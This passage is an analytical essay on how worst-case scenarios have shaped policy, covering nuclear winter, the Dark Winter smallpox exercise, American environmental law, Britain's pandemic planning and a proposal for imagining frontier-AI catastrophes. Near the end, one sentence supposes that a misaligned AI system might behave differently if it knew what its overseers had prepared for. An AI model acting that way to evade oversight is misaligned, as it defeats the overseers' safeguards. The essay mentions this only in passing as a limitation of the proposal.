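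Treating uncertainty as a reason for silence is another version of this mistake. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, wrote that people should postpone discussing some of the consequences of nuclear war until scientists better understood the assumptions. Yet the assumptions could have proved too mild. Sagan complained that some policymakers went further and thought it unwise to frighten the public while the country needed nuclear weapons to keep the peace. That objection concerns a claim's effect on its audience and would apply even if the claim were true.

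### Furedi and Clarke on reasoning from possibilities

The sociologists Frank Furedi and Lee Clarke disagree about whether it helps to think about what could happen, however unlikely. Furedi argued in 2009 that institutions had stopped asking how probable a danger was and started asking what could conceivably go wrong. He thinks this shift teaches people to see worst cases as normal and makes them feel powerless. Clarke defended "possibilistic" thinking in his 2006 book *Worst Cases*. In his view, people who look only at a disaster's low probability may fail to plan for its consequences. He wanted them to consider possibilities as well as probabilities.

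Clarke's approach works well for deciding what belongs in an emergency plan. A hospital that has never asked what it would do without electricity may find out too late that its backup generator is in the basement, where floodwater collects. Furedi's criticism applies when the hospital has to decide how much to spend, because it can imagine far more disasters than it can afford to prepare for.

They also disagree about how people react to frightening scenarios, a question researchers can study. Martin cites experiments on smoking in which strong warnings changed behaviour less than mild ones, and this supports Furedi. But Sunstein reports that more people buy earthquake insurance just after an earthquake and that the number falls as memories fade. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he suggests using vivid examples to get people to protect themselves from dangers they neglect, while warning that they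 may then overreact. How people react may depend on whether they have something useful to do. Insurance is easy to buy, whereas Martin thought that the peace movement had described the horrors of war well enough and needed to offer people more ways to act against it.

### Evidence of an intent to persuade

To show that an author used a scenario to persuade and not to inform, a critic needs evidence that the author knowingly withheld from the audience something that weakened it. This could include milder results that the author left out, private doubts about a claim made confidently in public, or an error that the author admitted to colleagues but kept repeating. A vivid style, a hired publicist and strong political views aren't enough, because an honest scientist who had discovered a terrible danger might have all three.

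By this standard, the 1983 campaign shows that the organisers wanted attention, which they never hid. Ehrlich's statements at the conference went beyond the evidence, but he may have believed them. The history of the TTAPS team's main case is more ambiguous. According to the atmospheric scientist Michael MacCracken, whose letter Martin cites, a draft had assumed a war of 10,000 megatons. After comments from colleagues, the team corrected a twofold error in the density of the smoke and also halved the size of the war, so the predicted effects stayed the same. The coincidence is harmless if they chose the smaller war because it was more realistic, but if they chose it to preserve the result, they were working backwards from a conclusion. We can't tell from the published paper which reason they had, though their notes from the time might show it.

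Critics' evidence needs the same scrutiny. Seitz had quoted several eminent physicists mocking nuclear winter, and Martin wrote to ask them whether the quotations were correct. Katz confirmed his. Freeman Dyson said his was wrong, though he couldn't prove he had never said it, and Richard Feynman couldn't remember. Victor Weisskopf, whom Seitz quoted as calling the science "terrible", thought he might have said "unreliable". The TTAPS team had told the *Wall Street Journal* that Weisskopf forcefully denied the remark.

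The clearest evidence of deliberate simplification concerns another of these quotations. Seitz, citing Kosta Tsipis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that a Soviet scientist had ridiculed the models at a meeting. The TTAPS team told the newspaper that Tsipis "flatly denies the whole thing". But in a January 1987 memo, Tsipis recalled that a Soviet scientist had criticised the use of climate models during a discussion of simple, one-dimensional ones. He believed that Seitz had wrongly applied the remark to more advanced models, but Seitz disputed this. Tsipis wrote that he and Sagan had agreed to simplify the reply because the difference would be hard to explain to readers, and that the published letter had simplified it further.

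## What worst-case assumptions have done to public policy

Governments have built worst cases into exercises, laws and emergency plans. Their effect on later decisions can be hard to judge because officials usually had other reasons to act. A worst case can do harm if it covers too little. Before 2020, for example, Britain had a very severe scenario for pandemic influenza but a mild one for other new infections.

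### Dark Winter

On 22 and 23 June 2001, twelve current and former American officials played the National Security Council in an exercise called Dark Winter, with the former senator Sam Nunn as president. In the scenario, terrorists release smallpox in three shopping malls and infect 3,000 people. By the thirteenth day, 16,000 people have fallen ill and the country has run out of vaccine.

The most quoted figures come from the last briefing. The exercise's script, Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), projects 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by 6 February. The designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, so the fourth generation of cases would number

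3,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 3,000,000.

The speaker's notes call the numbers "highly speculative". CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), which summarises an article by Johns Hopkins analysts, says the 3 million applied only if no more vaccine arrived and officials could not take broad measures to contain the disease. The first condition contradicted what the players had just heard in the same briefing, that new vaccine was expected in about four weeks, more than two weeks before 6 February.

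The exercise was still useful as a test. The players discovered that they had too little vaccine, that hospitals had no spare capacity, and that governors and federal officials would quarrel over who was in charge. They would probably have learned most of this even if the exercise had assumed that each patient infected three people instead of ten.

### Where the rate of ten came from

The designers of the Dark Winter exercise took the rate from 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973 and, according to CIDRAP News, did not mean it as a definitive prediction. But Barrett (2006), in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, argues that the exercise relied largely on one of these outbreaks, in Yugoslavia.

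That outbreak began when a pilgrim returned to Kosovo from Mecca in February 1972. He is thought to have infected 11 people without falling ill, but none of them were among the 37 passengers on his bus or the 21 members of his household. Doctors did not confirm the first case until mid-March, and about 175 people caught the disease. Kosovo had 5% of Yugoslavia's population but 71% of the cases. Barrett blames poor clinics and low vaccination rates among Kosovo's Albanians, which the exercise's briefings did not mention.

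The Yugoslav response was just as unusual. In *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues report that the government vaccinated 18 million people, about five times as many per case as in any other outbreak they considered. Without Yugoslavia, the average number of vaccinations per case falls from 14,411 to 6,370, but the median falls only from 2,155 to 1,801.

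A rate of ten fits the early weeks in Kosovo, where *A new method for the joint estimation of instantaneous reproductive number* estimates an initial rate of 10.9, although the 95% interval runs from 0 to 57.6. But it is too high for the European outbreaks as a group, which produced 573 cases, or about 17 per outbreak. If each outbreak had started with one patient and each patient had infected ten others for two rounds, the average would have been 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 cases.

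*Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945. In the median outbreak, each initial patient infected two people, and in more than two-thirds of outbreaks the figure was three or fewer, but the range was 0 to 38. The median was 1 when doctors recognised the first case and 5 when they didn't. In outbreaks that spread mainly in hospitals, it was 12.

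These figures may be too low for a modern attack, since many people in post-war Europe had been vaccinated, at least in childhood. A study that allowed for this estimated 4 to 6 infections per patient, rising to 10 to 12 in hospitals and poor, crowded populations (CIDRAP News, *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12*). An attacker could also choose conditions that favour spread more than those a returning traveller happens to meet. Weiss, Weiss and colleagues (2004) complained in *Rethinking Smallpox* that policymakers had not adequately considered a competent attack, perhaps with an engineered virus.

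A rate of ten is therefore severe but credible for the first round of an attack, when doctors don't yet know what they are treating. It is much less credible for three rounds in a row. *Detecting Differential Transmissibilities That Affect the Size of Self-Limited Outbreaks* estimates that in Europe, control measures cut transmission by about 75% after the imported cases. According to Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*, J. Michael Lane, who once ran the US smallpox eradication programme, called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate the sick effectively.

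Atlantic Storm, a 2005 exercise, used lower transmission rates. Each case caused 3 infections in the first round and 0.25 in the second, because of vaccination and other controls (Center for Health Security, 2022). The table applies different rates to the 3,000 people infected in Dark Winter.

| Infections per case | Second generation | Third generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 throughout (Dark Winter) | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
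| 10, then 2.5 after control measures | 30,000 | 75,000 | 187,500 |
| 2 throughout (historical median) | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| 3, then 0.25 (Atlantic Storm) | 9,000 | 2,250 | about 560 |

Keeping the transmission rate of ten but allowing for control measures makes the fourth generation of cases 16 times smaller. The organisers of Atlantic Storm still imagined simultaneous attacks on several countries, so they could challenge their players without a very high transmission rate.

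### Influence and coincidence

On 13 December 2002, eighteen months after Dark Winter, President Bush announced a smallpox vaccination programme. Vaccination was compulsory for about half a million military personnel. The civilian plan was voluntary and aimed to reach 10.5 million people in phases.

Officials knew about the exercise. Participants testified to Congress, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld mentioned it several times. Barrett writes that briefings for Vice President Cheney and the national security adviser won support for vaccination, but his only source is the website SourceWatch. In *Germ Boys and Yes Men*, an article hostile to the administration, Scahill quotes Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, who told the Washington Post that the briefing was dramatic, "but we were well on this road already".

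Libby had a reason to present the policy as his own idea, but other evidence supports him. In Democracy Now!'s *Germ Boys and Yes Men* (2005), Scahill himself traces Libby's interest in universal smallpox vaccination to his earlier years at the Defense Department. The Dark Winter script also mentions an existing government contract for 40 million doses of vaccine, so officials had begun buying more before the exercise. The exercise was followed by the September 11 attacks, the anthrax letters, and preparations for war with Iraq, which American officials suspected of having smallpox.

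The exercise probably made the danger more vivid and gave supporters of vaccination a convenient example. None of this evidence shows that officials used the exercise's transmission rate to decide how many people to vaccinate. The 10.5 million figure came mainly from the number of health and emergency workers, which would have been the same whether each patient infected two people or ten.

The rate should have mattered, though, because the vaccine could cause harm. The Dark Winter script says that as many as 1 in 5,000 people might have a serious complication, which would mean 2,100 among 10.5 million. Suppose that the programme would halve the number of smallpox cases, and count a complication as equal to a case. If an attack would cause 3 million cases, vaccination breaks even when the chance of an attack is

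2,100 / (0.5 × 3,000,000) = 0.0014,

or about 1 in 700. With two infections per case, the four generations add up to 45,000 cases, and the break-even chance is about 1 in 11. A reasonable official might have believed that an attack was likelier than 1 in 700 but not than 1 in 11. Applying Cheney's one percent doctrine would have meant skipping this calculation.

Health workers made their own judgement, and some hospitals refused to take part because of the smallpox vaccine's risks. The civilian campaign stopped in June 2003 after reaching about 38,000 people, though its first phase had aimed for half a million.

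### Worst cases in American environmental law

The National Environmental Policy Act requires American agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before they approve a major project. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued a rule for cases in which an agency lacked important information and could not get it at a reasonable cost. If the agency went ahead anyway, it had to describe the worst that could happen and say how likely that was.

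The rule therefore required agencies to assess both severity and likelihood, but the lawsuits that followed were mostly about severity. In 1983 a federal appeals court held that the Army Corps of Engineers had to consider the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo before permitting an oil port at Galveston, Texas. The same year, another appeals court required the Bureau of Land Management to analyse the worst case for herbicides in Oregon, even though the agency considered them safe. A judge then halted herbicide spraying in federal forests in the Pacific Northwest until the agencies completed these analyses.

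These decisions forced agencies to admit what they didn't know. But the rule set no limit on how bad a worst case could be, so an opponent of a project could always think of something worse. In 1986 the council withdrew the requirement, complaining that it led to endless speculation. Agencies now had to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate any reasonably foreseeable harm. That still included unlikely catastrophes, as long as the analysis was supported by credible evidence and wasn't pure conjecture.

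The Supreme Court considered the change in 1989, in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*. The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State, near the winter range of a large herd of mule deer. The state's game department warned that the herd might shrink by more than half. An appeals court had ordered a worst-case analysis, but the Supreme Court ruled that the National Environmental Policy Act did not require one and that the Council on Environmental Quality was entitled to change its rule. The disputed worst case was not especially far-fetched, since it came from the department that managed the deer. An agency applying the 1986 test properly would also have had to address the warning, but it would not have had to invent anything worse.

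A version of that test lasted until 2025, when the council withdrew all its regulations under the act. The act itself, as Congress amended it in 2023, requires agencies to consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects but doesn't mention unlikely catastrophes. How thoroughly an agency must discuss such catastrophes now depends on its own procedures and on the courts. The same administration has since moved to restrict the use of worst-case climate projections.

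### Britain's reasonable worst case

British emergency planners use a reasonable worst case, a severe but plausible version of each danger, to decide what the country should be able to cope with. For pandemic influenza, the government's 2011 strategy assumed that half the population might fall ill and that up to 2.5% of those people might die. In a population of 60 million, that is

60,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 750,000 deaths.

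In July 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, the UK government published a worst case of 65,000 deaths, but 457 people died. The gap doesn't by itself show that the estimate was unreasonable, since a worst case should usually turn out too high. In 2011, a House of Commons committee suspected that officials were choosing reasonable worst cases based partly on how much the government was willing to spend on preparing for them, and not only on the danger.

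The early figures for Covid-19 were close to the influenza ones. In late February 2020, the government's scientific advisers used a reasonable worst case in which 80% of people caught the virus and 1% of those infected died, which implied more than 500,000 deaths. On 16 March, a team at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody did anything to slow the virus. So the "worst case" was close to what scientists expected without countermeasures. The name may have misled ministers, because people who hear "worst case" tend to assume something milder is more likely.

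Britain went into lockdown on 23 March, and far fewer people died in the first wave than the estimated 510,000. That estimate assumed that nobody would take precautions, but some critics treated it as a failed forecast.

In October 2020, the government used worst cases that erred in opposite directions. Its advisers estimated that between 43,000 and 74,000 people in England were catching the virus each day, but the reasonable worst case for that month had been 12,000 to 13,000. On 31 October, when Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a second lockdown for England, his scientific advisers showed a chart that included a scenario of about 4,000 deaths a day. That scenario was several weeks old, and deaths were already well below the level it projected for that date.

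### Planning for influenza

The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in July 2024, concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The 2017 edition of the public risk register estimated that pandemic influenza could cause up to 750,000 deaths, and other emerging infectious diseases up to 100. Covid-19 has killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The planners had been very cautious about influenza but had badly underestimated the risk from other emerging diseases. American regulators were similarly inconsistent, overstating some chemical risks far more than others.

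The emphasis on influenza affected what the government bought and practised. It had spent more than £500 million on influenza drugs, which do nothing against a coronavirus. Its stockpile of protective equipment had no gowns. The 2011 strategy said that trying to stop a new influenza virus from spreading would be a waste of resources, so officials had few plans for mass testing or contact tracing. Some of the preparation was still useful in March 2020, when Parliament passed emergency powers quickly because officials had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic.

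Other countries had similar habits. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance*, which sets out research questions about global catastrophic risks, notes that many countries' exercises were largely about influenza and suggests this may have left them less ready for other viruses. In 2005, Scahill similarly complained that the American administration had requested $100 million for avian influenza in 2003 while seeking $6 billion for defences against anthrax and smallpox. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the $6 billion programme was to run for ten years.

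In 2016 British officials had already rehearsed for a coronavirus outbreak in an exercise called Alice, which dealt with Middle East respiratory syndrome. Participants identified a need for better plans for quarantine and contact tracing, but little was done in response. The inquiry also criticised planners for accepting their worst case as something to cope with instead of asking how to prevent it. Planners who start by assuming 750,000 deaths can easily end up concentrating on mortuary capacity.

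The inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on a single reasonable worst case for each risk and instead examine a wider range of scenarios, consider prevention, and assess how one emergency might worsen another. The government has done some of this. The risk register now describes a pandemic in general, not just influenza, and the health department says it plans for five routes by which diseases can spread. But the register's 2026 guide still uses one main pandemic scenario, which assumes, as in 2011, that half the population falls ill.

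The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, found that the UK's four governments had done "too little, too late" in early 2020. They already had an alarming worst-case scenario by then, so a lack of frightening numbers can't explain the delay.

### Separating stories from probabilities

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one group should imagine disasters and another should judge how likely they are. They designed the procedure for frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, because analysts can't yet list everything that might go wrong with it. Writers first produce a detailed story of a catastrophe. Insurance underwriters then independently estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. An agency adds the result to the estimates for disasters that have already occurred, publishes it and asks for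 another story.

American terrorism insurance is a partial precedent. Each year the US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. But the Treasury asks mainly about losses, so the exercise provides little evidence about whether underwriters can estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

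The proposal's basic calculation is an expected value. If an event happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, the expected annual loss is λξ. An analyst who doesn't deliberately imagine disasters might still think of this one, with probability π. On average, this analyst leaves out

(1 − π)λξ.

An event that happens once in 1,000 years and would cost $200 billion has an expected loss of $200 million a year. If an analyst has a 30% chance of thinking of it, the analysis will omit an average of $140 million a year in expected losses.

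This result depends on the underwriters being right on average. If they put the frequency at once in 100 years, the agency would overstate the loss by $1.8 billion a year, about 13 times what the unimaginative analyst missed. Carpenter and colleagues consider overanxious estimates, and they argue that independent underwriters can be sceptical of a frightening story because they didn't write it. In their model, though, this works only if the underwriters correct their estimates enough as the stories become more extreme. The paper has no data on whether they would, and nobody can check an estimate against a catastrophe that never happens.

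Detailed stories create another difficulty, because every added detail makes a story less probable. If an underwriter prices only a bomb at a particular street corner and hour, the danger will look negligible. Pricing all similar attacks together avoids this, but the underwriter then has to decide which attacks are similar, and the agency must not count the same danger again when the next story describes one of those attacks in Chicago.

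Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other problems. Writers may keep inventing disasters that resemble familiar ones, real catastrophes may come in clusters, and terrorists could learn from published stories. A misaligned AI system might also behave differently if it knew what its overseers had prepared for. The researchers also warn that regulators should not automatically choose the strictest rules in response to an imagined end of the world.

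### What other procedures would have changed

The simplest procedure is to state a probability with every worst case, as the 1978 American rule required. Dark Winter's organisers could have given separate ranges for the chance of an attack and the chance that each patient would infect ten others through three rounds. Officials could then have seen whether vaccination passed the break-even point. In the herbicide cases, judges could have insisted on the probability as firmly as on the worst case. Britain would have gained little from this, because its planners already scored likelihood and severity separately. Their mistake was to use a mild scenario for any new disease other than influenza.

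The 1986 test of credible evidence might have helped more there. SARS had killed almost 800 people around the world in 2003, and people with few symptoms can spread many other respiratory viruses. A severe coronavirus pandemic was therefore more than conjecture, and a limit of 100 deaths would have been hard to defend. In Dark Winter, the test would have allowed a rate of ten in the first round but not in every round. The test works badly for dangers that nobody has evidence of yet, and would have excluded nuclear winter before 1983.

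Several scenarios, as the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended, would have shown Dark Winter's players which lessons depended on the transmission rate. An American agency could have presented a likely spill as well as the loss of a whole supertanker. In Britain, a severe coronavirus scenario might have led officials to buy gowns and plan for mass testing. But British officials had already practised for a coronavirus in Exercise Alice, so someone also has to be responsible for acting on an exercise's findings.

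Independent underwriters would probably have made the most difference to Dark Winter. They would have asked why Yugoslavia's outbreak should represent 34 outbreaks, and noticed that new vaccine was due before the epidemic reached 3 million cases. They would still have struggled to estimate how likely terrorists were to obtain the virus. The procedure would cost more than it was worth for a ski resort or a herd of deer, though it might suit an oil port. Its effect in Britain is harder to guess. Writers would probably have produced a story about a deadly coronavirus, since officials had done so in 2016, but underwriters in 2019 might have relied on the same experts who expected no more than 100 deaths.
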